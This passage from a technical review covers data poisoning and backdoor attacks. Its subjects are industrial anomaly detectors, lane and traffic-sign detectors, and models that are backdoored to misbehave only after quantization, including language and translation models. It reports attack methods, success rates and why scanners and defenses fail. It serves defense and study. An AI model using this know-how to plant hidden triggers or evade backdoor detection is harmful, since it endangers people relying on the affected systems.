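Approval helps only if staff know what to compare. A technician who only looked at the fan during the attack would have seen it running normally. Counting the models would have been more informative, since the fan had one normal state and the monitor had learned two. Because the false readings were in a separate model, the owner could also have deleted that model and kept the one trained on real readings. However, a change in the surroundings can create a new pattern when nobody has touched the machine,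 and staff who approve many harmless changes may stop checking them.

Trusted reference data would make the check less dependent on staff. The maker could store recordings of known faults and reject any new model that reconstructs one of them well. This would probably have caught the poisoned model in the experiment, because that model gave a low error on the weighted fan. But this method covers only recorded faults, and a laboratory recording may not match the machine on site, which is why the monitor learns there.

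A second sensor could reveal that the first one's readings are false. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, warn that redundant sensors protect against failures but not against targeted attacks, because they often share a location, protection and supplier. Two identical accelerometers side by side might both respond to the same sound. A sensor measuring something else, such as the motor's current, would be harder to manipulate in the same way, but might not detect a slight imbalance.

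Shielding the accelerometer from sound would act earlier, by preventing the false readings that the monitor would otherwise learn from. The shield would have to block airborne sound while letting the machine's own vibration through, and it would not help against someone who falsifies the readings by other means.

### Limiting what a detector can learn

Kravchik and colleagues tested limits on learning in a related system, an autoencoder that detects attacks on a water treatment plant. The plant's operator retrains the detector regularly because the plant's normal behavior changes. The attacker controls a sensor and wants the detector to accept a false water-level reading, which could make a tank overflow. The researchers simulated this with recordings from a scaled-down plant and assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector.

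The water plant's detector learns only from data that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to change the readings in small steps. The vibration monitor has no such rule during its training phase, when a large deviation causes it to train a new model. Copying the water plant's rule would not work, because the first model would also flag a legitimate second speed as a fault.

The rule did not protect the water plant either. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, February 2020) had found that such a detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the recordings. Their later study with Biggio largely reversed that finding. Poisoning hid all seven attacks tested when the detector examined very short sequences of readings, and six when it examined longer ones. The seventh, a slow false fall in the water level, had needed only one or two poisoned samples under the usual alarm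 threshold, but poisoning failed to hide it with the longer sequences after the researchers halved the threshold.

Lowering the threshold therefore limited poisoning effectively. In these recordings it could be lowered further without causing false alarms, though readings from a real plant may vary more. Longer sequences also made poisoning harder, and reduced the detection score only from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831.

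They also ran two detectors in parallel, one for short sequences and one for long, and let either raise the alarm. On artificial signals, the larger of two falsifications took 8 and 5 poisoned samples when the detectors were attacked separately, and 62 when both were attacked at once. The vibration monitor uses the opposite rule, since one model accepting a reading is enough to prevent an alarm. It can't let any one of its speed models raise the alarm, because each would do so at every other speed, but it could use two different detectors for each speed.

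### How little contamination is enough

The choice of detector also matters. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, compared eleven detectors on recordings from the same water treatment plant. They simulated contamination by adding attack readings to the supposedly normal training data, and measured each detector's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are genuine.

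Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the training data reduced one detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335. This detector measures the distance from a new reading to its fifth-nearest training example, so five attack readings in the training data are enough to make a later attack close to them look familiar. As with the smallest-error rule, a few bad examples can outweigh thousands of good ones. The score of an autoencoder for sequences of readings fell from 0.881 to 0.440. A simpler autoencoder, which examines single readings, had a more gradual decline, from 0.867 to about 0.566 with 10% added.

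The scores of four detectors that summarize the training data more broadly fell by at most 0.068, but they started lower, between 0.733 and 0.814. The most stable of these detectors missed about 42% of attacks even after clean training, so its stability is of limited use.

Ozbek and colleagues reset each detector's threshold on clean, labeled data after the contamination, but the vulnerable detectors' scores still collapsed. Using trusted data only to set the threshold is therefore not enough to protect them. The test may overstate the damage from unfamiliar attacks, because the random split could put one reading in the contamination and another, taken moments later, in the test data. It better represents an attacker who, like the one in the fan experiment, trains the detector on the same event they want to hide.

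### Finding poisoned data in wearables and networks

Another approach is to sanitize the data by removing or correcting poisoned examples before a model learns from them. Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, gave large language models motion readings from phones and watches with activity labels such as "walking". The researchers had changed the labels to simulate poisoning, and the language models had to identify wrong labels and suggest the right ones.

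With a few correct examples in the prompt, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini detected and corrected every wrong label. But the researchers tested the models only on poisoned samples. A program that always answered "poisoned" would also have detected every one, and the test doesn't measure how often the models would reject good data.

The results without examples suggest that this concern is real. On one data set, ChatGPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the wrong labels but corrected only 13% of those it flagged, less than the 20% expected from guessing among the five other activities. ChatGPT-4 corrected 83%, so it evidently used the readings. The method would still be a poor fit for the vibration monitor, which has no labels to check and whose false readings imitate a real fault. The method also sends sensor data to an outside service, which loses part of the benefit of learning on the device.

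Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, studied classifiers that learn continuously from the network traffic of connected devices. They simulated poisoning by changing labels or adding noise to the data. As a defense, they used a form of adversarial training that adds a manipulated copy of the training data to each update.

The defense raised one classifier's F1 score from 0.049 to 0.904 when all labels were wrong, but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.124 when all were correct. This is probably because the task, judging by the scores, has two categories, so changing a wrong label corrects it and changing a correct one adds an error. Because the defense does this much damage to clean data, it is usable only if the owner already knows that the data is poisoned.

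Nwokoye and colleagues also examined whether drift alarms reveal poisoning. None coincided with a changed label, and in one test with noise, only one of 24 alarms coincided with an altered sample. These counts are hard to interpret, because 40% of the training samples in that test were altered, and 24 alarms at random points would have matched about ten times. The total number of alarms is clearer evidence. One classifier triggered 13 alarms with clean data and 13 when 40% of the labels were wrong, so an operator could not have told the two cases apart by counting alarms.

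## Lane and sign detectors with hidden triggers

Unlike the poisoned vibration monitor, which misses its fault whenever the fault occurs, a backdoored model errs only when a trigger is present, and the attacker can decide when that is. For a car's camera, the trigger can be an object on the road or a mark on a sign. Two 2025 studies tested such triggers with real objects, one on models that detect lane markings and the other on models that recognize traffic signs.

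### How a model learns a false association

Suppose a classifier uses a linear score to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, where a positive score means "stop" and a negative score means "speed limit". One of its inputs, t, is 1 if a certain sticker is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. A typical stop sign scores +3 from its other features. An attacker adds training pictures of stop signs with the sticker and labels them "speed limit". The training program can fit both these pictures and the correctly labeled ones by giving t a weight of −5. A stop sign with the sticker then scores 3 − 5 = −2 and is classified as a speed limit sign, while a stop sign without it still scores 3.

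The maker tests the model on pictures without the sticker, where the sticker input t is always 0, so the harmful weight has no effect however many such pictures are tested. A real network has no separate input for the sticker and has to recognize it with units that may also serve other purposes, so its accuracy on clean pictures can change slightly.

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested backdoors on three simple classifiers for small pictures of digits and clothing. With 5% to 20% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 96.7% to 100% of pictures with the trigger, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Randomly wrong labels, a cruder form of poisoning, lowered the accuracy of two of the classifiers by up to 7 points. The third, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than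 1 point, so an accuracy test can miss even crude poisoning.

### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the idea of hidden triggers in *BadNets*. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model, or downloads a ready-made one, and checks only its accuracy. Their detector sorted US road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They trained three versions, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note. Every version misread more than 90% of stop signs bearing its trigger as speed limits. Average accuracy on signs without triggers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without a trigger.

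One backdoored version recognized only 76.3% of ordinary speed limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the clean model. The averages do not show this drop, but a customer who checked each category separately might have become suspicious.

The physical test used one real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the model labeled the sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A plain note was enough because training had already linked it to the wrong label, whereas stickers that fool an unpoisoned model need a specially computed pattern.

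### Cones and mud on the road

A lane detector outputs the positions of the lane lines, which a driver-assistance system can use for steering. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in such models. Their attack used an image generator to add a natural-looking trigger, either a patch of mud or a traffic cone, to the training pictures. Earlier attacks had often used conspicuous patches.

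The attacker in this study has access to the training data and knows which model the victim will use. In the main experiments, the researchers poisoned 10% of the data. They trained four models to make three kinds of error:

- Offset: all lane lines shift sideways by 60 pixels, in pictures 1,640 pixels wide.
- Disappearance: the model reports no lanes.
- Rotation: the lane lines turn away from their true direction.

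The table gives the results for mud triggers added digitally to pictures of city traffic.

| Model | Clean accuracy, honest | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Offset success | Disappearance success | Rotation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.01% | 74.20% | 74.19% | 81.65% | 73.45% |
| ADNet | 85.51% | 82.37% | 68.17% | 66.49% | 64.82% |
| SCNN | 69.75% | 68.75% | 68.69% | 76.19% | 67.34% |
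| RESA | 78.98% | 77.39% | 76.86% | 78.15% | 65.15% |

Clean accuracy is the share of points along the lane lines that the model places within 20 pixels of their true position. Offset and rotation success is the share it places within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position, and disappearance success is the share of lanes that vanish. LaneATT placed 74.20% of points at their true positions without the trigger and 74.19% at the shifted positions with it. The offset backdoor therefore worked about as well as the model itself, and a much higher success rate was hardly possible. ADNet resisted better, with offset success 14 percentage points below clean accuracy. On a second data set, of highway driving, average attack success ranged from 80.66% to 95.43%.

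For the physical test, the researchers placed two types of cone in four closed-road environments and took 100 photographs by day and night. LaneATT's offset backdoor had a success rate of 57% on these photographs and 62% on a separate set of 50 with real mud. The researchers then digitally added rain, blur and occlusion to 100 pictures with the trigger, which lowered the rate to 45%, 48% and 49% respectively. They call these drops slight, but the rain eliminated about a fifth of the successes.

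By the paper's definition, 57% is again a share of lane points, although the round numbers would also fit a count of photographs. Liao and colleagues report no results for an unpoisoned model on the same photographs, so ordinary errors in unfamiliar scenes may account for part of the 57%. Such errors are unlikely to explain most of it, because a misplaced point counts only if it lands near the false position.

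The researchers scored a model on still images and did not show a production car steering off course. Still images can't be used to determine whether a car's controller would reject lane lines that suddenly jump sideways, or follow them if the cone stayed in view for long enough.

An everyday trigger is also risky for the attacker, since a backdoor that responded to every cone would soon be discovered at roadworks. The researchers chose triggers that differed measurably from similar objects in the clean data, where they found only 129 pictures with cone-like shapes. A test drive past many kinds of cone would therefore be a reasonable check, but it might not include the kind that triggers the backdoor.

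### Signs marked with fluorescent ink

A cone used as a trigger affects every car with a poisoned model that passes it, until someone removes the cone. *FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests a mark in fluorescent ink that is invisible under normal conditions but shows up under ultraviolet light, so an attacker can switch the trigger on and off. The paper assumes that the attacker controls the entire training process and uploads the finished model to a public platform.

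The group tested two object detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures in words. The backdoors made the models overlook a sign, read a blank sign as a stop sign, or mistake another sign for a stop sign. In 104 photographs taken 5 meters from the sign at 1,000 lux, the attacks' success rate ranged from 94.23% to 100% across all models and goals. The detectors' precision on clean pictures fell by an average of only 0.14%.

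The attack succeeded less often in other conditions. At 3,000 lux, its success rate was between 83.65% and 90.38% for the three models tested. The rate was 89.42% to 93.27% in rain and 87.50% to 92.31% in fog, and it fell significantly when the camera was more than 20 meters away. The production cars on the parking roof faced 25,000 to 30,000 lux, at least eight times the brightest level measured in these tests. Yuan and colleagues also report 91.35% to 96.15% in sunny weather, but the sign was probably not in full sunlight, because Faster R-CNN did better in that test than at 3,000 lux. The evidence is therefore strongest for shade, dusk and night.

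The ink's higher success rates don't show that it is a better trigger than a cone, because the ink study counts photographs and the lane study counts lane points. The training also differed, since Yuan and colleagues used photographs of the real trigger in different conditions, while the lane model learned only from generated cones. *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work by Doan and colleagues in which backdoors trained with synthetic triggers generalized poorly to physical traffic signs. The ink and lane studies both tested models rather than a complete vehicle.

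### Why the first defenses failed

Liao and colleagues tried to remove the offset backdoor from LaneATT by training it further on clean data. After 50 passes through the data, the attack's success rate had fallen only from 74.19% to 63.68%. The linear example suggests why. In clean pictures t is always 0, so its weight doesn't affect the error, and further training leaves that weight at −5. In a network with shared units, clean training can weaken the association, but only indirectly.

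They also tried pruning, which removes units to try to delete those that respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found groups of units in their sign detector that were active only when the trigger was present, but LaneATT's backdoor was harder to isolate. Removing 50 of the 512 units in one layer lowered the attack's success rate to 73.67%. Removing 400 lowered it to 15.87%, but clean accuracy fell to 21.19%, which left the model useless.

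As a third defense, the group prompted Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to look for anything unusual in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. These low rates are unsurprising because cones and mud are common on roads.

Yuan and colleagues also tested JPEG compression and STRIP as defenses. JPEG compression discards fine detail and can destroy triggers made of tiny pixel changes, but a glowing mark survives it, and the attack's success rate stayed at 96.15% or higher. They also applied the compression during training, which a customer who downloads a finished model can't do. STRIP lays different pictures over the input and flags it if the classifier's prediction stays suspiciously constant. It lowered the success rate by an average of only 2.88 percentage points. The mark sits in the main area of the sign, where the added pictures can cover it,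 so the prediction changes much as it would for a clean sign.

### Repairing and screening detectors

Clean data lacks the trigger, so Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, add a stand-in for it without knowing what it looks like. Their method is a form of adversarial training that uses perturbations that make the detector miss or misname an object. Because the backdoor makes errors easy to cause, the search for perturbations tends to find ones that exploit it. In the linear example, a perturbation that raised t above 0 would make the harmful weight affect the output, and training could then reduce that weight.

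With about 100 clean pictures of traffic signs, this repair reduced the median attack success rate to 3.7%, compared with 65.3% for the best of the ordinary fine-tuning and pruning methods. With a quarter as many pictures, the rate was 10.8%. The repair reduced the detector's precision on clean pictures by up to a tenth. Backdoors that make the detector miss signs were harder to remove than those that make it misclassify them, with median success rates of 25.1% and 1.4% after the repair. The method also assumes that the trigger affects the object it is on, which isn't true of a cone that shifts every lane line in the picture.

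*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cleans the model's inputs and leaves the model unchanged. It makes 45 degraded copies of each picture, restores them with an image generator, runs the detector on all of them and keeps only the objects that appear consistently. In one test with a checkerboard trigger, this cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 1.5% and kept precision almost normal. With a trigger that looked like a real object, between 6.7% and 46% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model, data and type of attack. Such a trigger may survive because the generator can restore it as part of the scene, and a traffic cone would pose the same problem. The computing load is also an obstacle in a car, because at 20 frames a second the system would have to restore and analyze 900 pictures every second.

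A maker can also screen a model for backdoors before installing it. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistScan, which examines the many candidate objects that a detector proposes before it discards most of them. In a model without a backdoor, each category's share of these candidates is close to its share of the training data. Backdoor training shifts these shares, even on pictures without the trigger. In a test of 288 models, DistScan classified 96.99% correctly.

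That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the same models and kept only backdoors with a very strong effect. In tests with further attacks and detector types, DistScan averaged 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It also requires the frequency of each category in the training data. A lane detector has few categories, so the method may not work on one. None of the studies that introduced these three defenses reports a test on lane detectors.

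### Checking the source and the labels

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file is altered. In 2017 Gu and colleagues examined a popular collection of ready-made models and found one whose file didn't match its published hash. None of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. The cause was probably a forgotten update, but a malicious replacement could also have gone unnoticed. Another 22 models had no published hash.

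Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which show who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature can't show that the publisher was honest, so it would not stop the attacker in the ink study, who publishes the backdoored model. Makers should also screen the compressed version they install, because some backdoors stay dormant until the model is quantized.

Poisoned training examples may be easier to detect from their labels than from their pictures. The mud in a poisoned picture looks natural, but the label for an offset attack puts the lane lines 60 pixels away from the painted ones, so a reviewer who sees the label drawn over the picture could notice the mismatch. The image-forensics programs that Liao and colleagues tested caught fewer than 3% of the altered pictures, but these programs don't examine labels.

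If 10% of the pictures are poisoned, a reviewer who recognizes every false label has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of finding none in a random sample of 100 pictures. If only 1% are poisoned, the chance is 37%, and the reviewer needs to check about 300 pictures to bring it below 5%. This takes little work compared with labeling the data.

Retraining on trusted data helps only if it updates the layers that contain the backdoor. Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who downloads the backdoored US sign detector and retrains its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model classified 74.9% of clean pictures correctly, slightly more than a model that started from a detector without the backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other model. Training a new model from scratch avoids an inherited backdoor, but the maker needs enough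 trusted data and has to pay for the full training.

It is uncertain how often an attacker could alter a manufacturer's data. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of 271 AI practitioners, found that access to training data is often restricted and that research on poisoning assumes unrealistically large shares of alterable data. The 10% share in the lane study is open to this objection, but the offset attack on LaneATT still had a success rate of 64.27% with 1% of the data poisoned (177 pictures, according to the paper). Detailed knowledge of the model wasn't essential either, since triggers in random positions had a success rate of 68.52% with 10% poisoned.

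The lane attacker needs to change both pictures and labels, and later put the trigger object on the road. An outsider would find this difficult if a carmaker collects pictures with its own cars and labels them itself. An employee, a labeling contractor or the publisher of a public data set would find it much easier. If a company builds its product on a downloaded model, an attacker who publishes that model doesn't need access to the company's data.

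## Backdoors that appear when a model is compressed

A company that downloads a model usually checks it as delivered, with 32-bit weights, and then quantizes it to fit the product. Unless the company checks it again, nobody has examined the version that runs on the device. Researchers have built models that pass inspection at full precision and misbehave only after quantization, which is called a quantization-conditioned backdoor. Quantization alone causes the misbehavior in some of these models, while others also need a trigger in the input.

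### How rounding changes a model

Suppose quantization rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2. The difference between them grows from 0.002 to 0.1. At full precision the two weights have almost the same effect, so an inspector has no reason to care which side of 0.15 a weight is on.

Rounding one weight rarely matters, but small changes to many weights can add up, as small changes to pixels do. For example, suppose a linear score has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights between −1 and 1. With 8 bits, the permitted values are about 0.0078 apart, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0039. In an ordinary model the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.07. If all the weights moved up by the maximum, the score would rise by 3.9, about 55 times as much. With 4 bits,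 the permitted values are 17 times as far apart, so both changes in the score are 17 times as large.

Rounding also discards information. Weights of 0.06 and 0.14 both become 0.1, so many full-precision models turn into the same compressed model. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two models with identical quantized versions can behave differently at full precision. A model that behaves well before quantization may therefore misbehave afterward.

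Large differences in behavior between a model and its quantized version are unlikely to arise by accident. In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) added random noise to the weights of an image classifier 40 times, and quantization never lowered its accuracy by more than 13%. For a much larger change, someone has to prepare the weights or interfere with the rounding.

### When the supplier prepares the model

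In one scenario, a buyer trusts the supplier of a ready-made model and quantizes it with software that has not been tampered with. However, the supplier has trained the model to behave differently once it is quantized.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea on four image classifiers, using two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and Tiny ImageNet (200 categories). Under their crudest attack, a ResNet18 network classified 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 32 bits but 10.0% when compressed to 8 bits, which is no better than guessing. A clean model's accuracy stayed at 93.6%.

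Another attack targeted a single category. ResNet18's accuracy on that category fell from 98.9% to 0.0% when the model was compressed to 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other nine rose from 91.8% to 92.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.2%, and a buyer who didn't check each category separately might accept that drop as a normal effect of compression.

The researchers also planted backdoors that activated only when the model had been quantized and the picture contained a trigger. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a similar attack, PQBackdoor, and reports that it worked with TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two widely used toolkits for putting models on phones and other small devices. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the buyer using unusual software.

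In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) repeated the backdoor experiment by Hong and colleagues and compared the result with ordinary backdoors, which work at every precision. The trigger was a white square in the corner of the picture. The table gives their averages for Tiny ImageNet.

| Network | Type of backdoor | Attack success, 32-bit | Attack success, 8-bit | Attack success, 4-bit | Clean accuracy, 32-bit | Clean accuracy, 8-bit | Clean accuracy, 4-bit |
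|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 98.12% | 98.09% | 94.28% | 39.75% | 39.70% | 33.98% |
| AlexNet | Quantization-activated | 0.76% | 96.83% | 93.67% | 40.39% | 39.59% | 33.83% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 98.68% | 99.07% | 97.90% | 40.11% | 39.97% | 12.16% |
| MobileNetV2 | Quantization-activated | 0.64% | 97.89% | 99.15% | 41.59% | 40.15% | 12.44% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary | 99.35% | 99.44% | 99.47% | 56.80% | 56.75% | 53.11% |
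| ResNet18 | Quantization-activated | 1.29% | 99.13% | 99.47% | 56.87% | 56.30% | 52.78% |
| VGG16 | Ordinary | 98.74% | 98.72% | 99.76% | 41.32% | 41.26% | 38.68% |
| VGG16 | Quantization-activated | 0.81% | 73.39% | 98.74% | 41.70% | 40.82% | 33.44% |

At 32 bits, the trigger has almost no effect on the quantization-activated models. With 200 categories, a model without a backdoor would assign about 0.5% of pictures to the attacker's category anyway. At 8 bits, the trigger works about as reliably on three of the four networks as on networks with an ordinary backdoor, and clean accuracy falls by less than 1.5 percentage points.

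VGG16 is the exception. Its 8-bit success rate had a standard deviation of 47.54 points between runs, close to the largest possible for an average of 73.39%, so the backdoor must have worked almost fully in most runs and hardly at all in at least one. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor never became active at 8 bits, with a success rate of 12.80%, but its success rate reached 90.28% at 4 bits.

Other kinds of compression can have the same effect. Evans and Tanner trained ResNet18 with a backdoor that activates when small weights are removed. Deleting the smallest 10% of weights raised the attack's success rate on Tiny ImageNet from 0.68% to 98.55%.

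### When the quantization tool is compromised

A malicious quantization tool or online service can add a backdoor to a model that its maker trained cleanly. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with an attack named QuRA. The maker gives the tool a trained model and a small set of unlabeled pictures, which many honest tools also require. The tool returns a smaller model that works normally until its input contains a trigger. The attacker needs no access to the maker's training.

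Chen and colleagues cite a precedent for this kind of malicious software, a 2024 attack that reached more than 170,000 users through fake Python infrastructure. The attack shows that attackers can get malicious code into developers' tools, but it did not involve quantization.

QuRA's results on Tiny ImageNet depend strongly on the network and the precision. The third network in the table, ViT, is a small vision transformer.

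| Network | Precision | Clean accuracy, honest tool | Clean accuracy, compromised tool | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4-bit | 53.01% | 53.42% | 78.48% |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 53.40% | 20.48% | 95.25% |
| VGG-16 | 4-bit | 50.15% | 51.08% | 89.89% |
| VGG-16 | 8-bit | 50.70% | 41.07% | 98.53% |
| ViT | 4-bit | 67.46% | 73.22% | 99.96% |
| ViT | 8-bit | 73.73% | 74.72% | 98.13% |

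Before quantization, clean accuracy was 55.44% for ResNet-18, 52.48% for VGG-16 and 78.39% for ViT. The trigger already made ViT give the attacker's answer on 30.89% of images, compared with 0.82% for ResNet-18 and 2.52% for VGG-16. Part of the attack's success on ViT therefore comes from the trigger pattern itself, which acts to some extent as an adversarial example.

At 4 bits, the compromised tool produced more accurate models than the uncompromised one, so the maker would have no reason for suspicion. At 8 bits, the permitted values are closer together, so the tool has less room to change the model. The 8-bit attack on ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by 33 points, which any test would reveal. On CIFAR-10, the 8-bit attack on the same network lowered accuracy by only about 3 points but succeeded in just 35.10% of cases. ViT had no such protection at 8 bits. Many small devices use 8-bit models,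 so their risk depends largely on the type of network. However, some microcontrollers have so little memory that their makers use 4 bits or fewer.

Unlike someone who buys a model, the maker has a trustworthy original. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing its weights with those of the compressed version. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.1 never moves a weight by more than 0.05, so if 0.13 has become 0.2, the tool hasn't rounded to the nearest multiple. Some honest tools also do this to certain weights to preserve accuracy, so the discrepancy doesn't prove an attack. If the procedure has no random steps, the maker could also quantize the model with a second, independently obtained copy of the tool and compare the two files. Neither comparison helps against a dishonest model supplier, because in that case the tool rounds correctly.

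### Scanning a compressed model

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested whether backdoor detectors developed for full-precision models also work on compressed ones. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on German traffic signs, each with an ordinary BadNets-type backdoor, and applied five detectors to each network at three precisions. The detectors found the backdoor in 2 of 10 tests at 32 bits, none at 8 bits and 1 of 10 at 4 bits. The backdoors still worked after compression, with success rates of at least 99.4% at 8 bits and 91.0% at 4 bits.

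All three detections came from Neural Cleanse. For each category, this method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any picture to that category. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. On the 32-bit CIFAR-10 model, the pattern for the attacker's category had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across categories. On the 8-bit model, the pattern for every category had a size of 27.9, so no category stood out.

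Pandey and Ye attribute this to rounding, which hinders gradient-based searches, including those for adversarial examples. A simpler explanation for the identical sizes may be that the PyTorch function they used for the 8-bit models normally converts only fully connected layers, and ResNet-18, the network in both tests, has just one. This would explain why accuracy and attack success changed by less than a tenth of a point. Chen and colleagues note that current tools don't directly support gradient calculations for quantized models, so the search may have had no usable gradient.

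If so, an inspector could store the rounded weights in a 32-bit format, which preserves the effect of the rounding, and scan that version. Pandey and Ye built their 4-bit models this way, and Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, but few makers would have installed that model anyway, because its clean accuracy had fallen from 90.8% to 52.7%. Neural Cleanse also flagged seven of nine models compressed with QuRA, but none after Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to avoid detection.

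The 8-bit result is therefore weak evidence that rounding hides backdoors, but good evidence that a detector can fail without warning on a compressed model. The four other detectors failed even at 32 bits, using the settings from their original papers, and the study gives no false-alarm rate. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning the model before quantization and validating the exact configuration that the maker will deploy. Scanning the original model suits ordinary backdoors, but it can miss one that is dormant until quantization and can't find one that the quantization tool adds.

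### Removing the backdoor by task arithmetic

Hong and colleagues found that only retraining removed their attacks consistently. Retraining just the last layer for a new task was not enough.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) proposes a less demanding repair called QVec. It borrows from task arithmetic, which edits models by adding and subtracting weights. After a model is trained for a new task, its new weights minus its old ones represent what it has learned. Adding that difference to the old weights gives the model the new ability, and subtracting it can weaken the ability. QVec treats quantization as if it were such training, with the backdoor as the unwanted ability.

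The repair has three steps. The owner quantizes the model once and calculates how far each weight moved. The owner then shifts the original weights a little in the opposite direction, and finally quantizes the shifted model. In symbols, with W for the original weights and Q(W) for the rounded ones:

corrected weights = W − α × (Q(W) − W)

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the rounding step is 0.1. Rounding lowers a weight of 0.149 by 0.049, to 0.1. The correction adds half that amount to the original weight, giving 0.1735, which rounds to 0.2. A weight of 0.11 rises only to 0.115 and still rounds to 0.1. The correction therefore reverses the rounding only for weights near a midpoint between two rounded values.

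With a small α, the repair can do little damage because it reverses the rounding only of weights near the midpoint. Rounding 0.149 to 0.2 instead of 0.1, for example, increases the error only from 0.049 to 0.051. Such changes hardly affect a model without a backdoor, but they disrupt a backdoor that depends on many of these weights rounding in a particular direction. A larger α also reverses the rounding of weights farther from the midpoint, which lowers accuracy.

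The table shows results against the attack by Hong and colleagues, using only values of α that preserved at least 98% of the previous accuracy.

| Network and pictures | Precision | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 98.24% | 0.43% | 90.23% | 91.52% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 97.52% | 1.74% | 92.73% | 91.40% |
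| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 8-bit | 99.69% | 1.54% | 60.26% | 58.39% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 4-bit | 99.01% | 1.91% | 58.35% | 56.75% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 96.68% | 5.21% | 86.44% | 90.26% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 97.88% | 14.30% | 67.92% | 82.17% |

Yang and colleagues describe the suppression as consistent, but MobileNetV2, a network designed for small devices, is a partial exception. An earlier defense called LAC, which corrects values inside the network during quantization, lowered the attack's success rate on the 4-bit version to 1.33% and kept accuracy higher, at 85.45%. For another attack, on a 4-bit ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, no value of α met QVec's 98% requirement. In such cases QVec leaves the model unchanged, so the backdoor remains. Relaxing the requirement to 95% reduced the attack's success rate from 96.60% to 10.03%.

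QVec requires little computation, because the owner only has to try several values of α and doesn't retrain the model. It selects the value with the lowest attack success rate among those that preserve enough accuracy. Measuring that rate requires examples of the attack, but Yang and colleagues assume elsewhere that the owner doesn't know the trigger. An owner without examples can check only accuracy, in which case the results in the table may be too optimistic.

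Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, raise the same objection and independently tested QVec on four language models. QVec reduced every attack's success rate to 6.22% or less, but lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 4.87 to 11.44 points. Their own method runs harmless text through the model before and after quantization, compares the outputs of each part, and adds a small correction for the largest differences. It needs no examples of an attack. A compact version takes about 3.2% more memory and kept the success rate below 6% in most tests. They tested the method only on language models, so its value for image classifiers on small devices is unknown.

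QVec and ReQOR both use the full-precision model as the reference for good behavior, so neither removes a backdoor that is already active in that model. QVec also relies on an uncompromised quantization tool, because a compromised one can put a backdoor into the corrected model too. Yang and colleagues exclude this case.

### Translation models and a different quantizer

The supplier in these attacks has to guess how the buyer will quantize the model. Dardini and colleagues tested how much a wrong guess matters, using two models that translate English into Ukrainian. They trained the models to swap "enemy" and "ally" in military messages after quantization, with no trigger needed.

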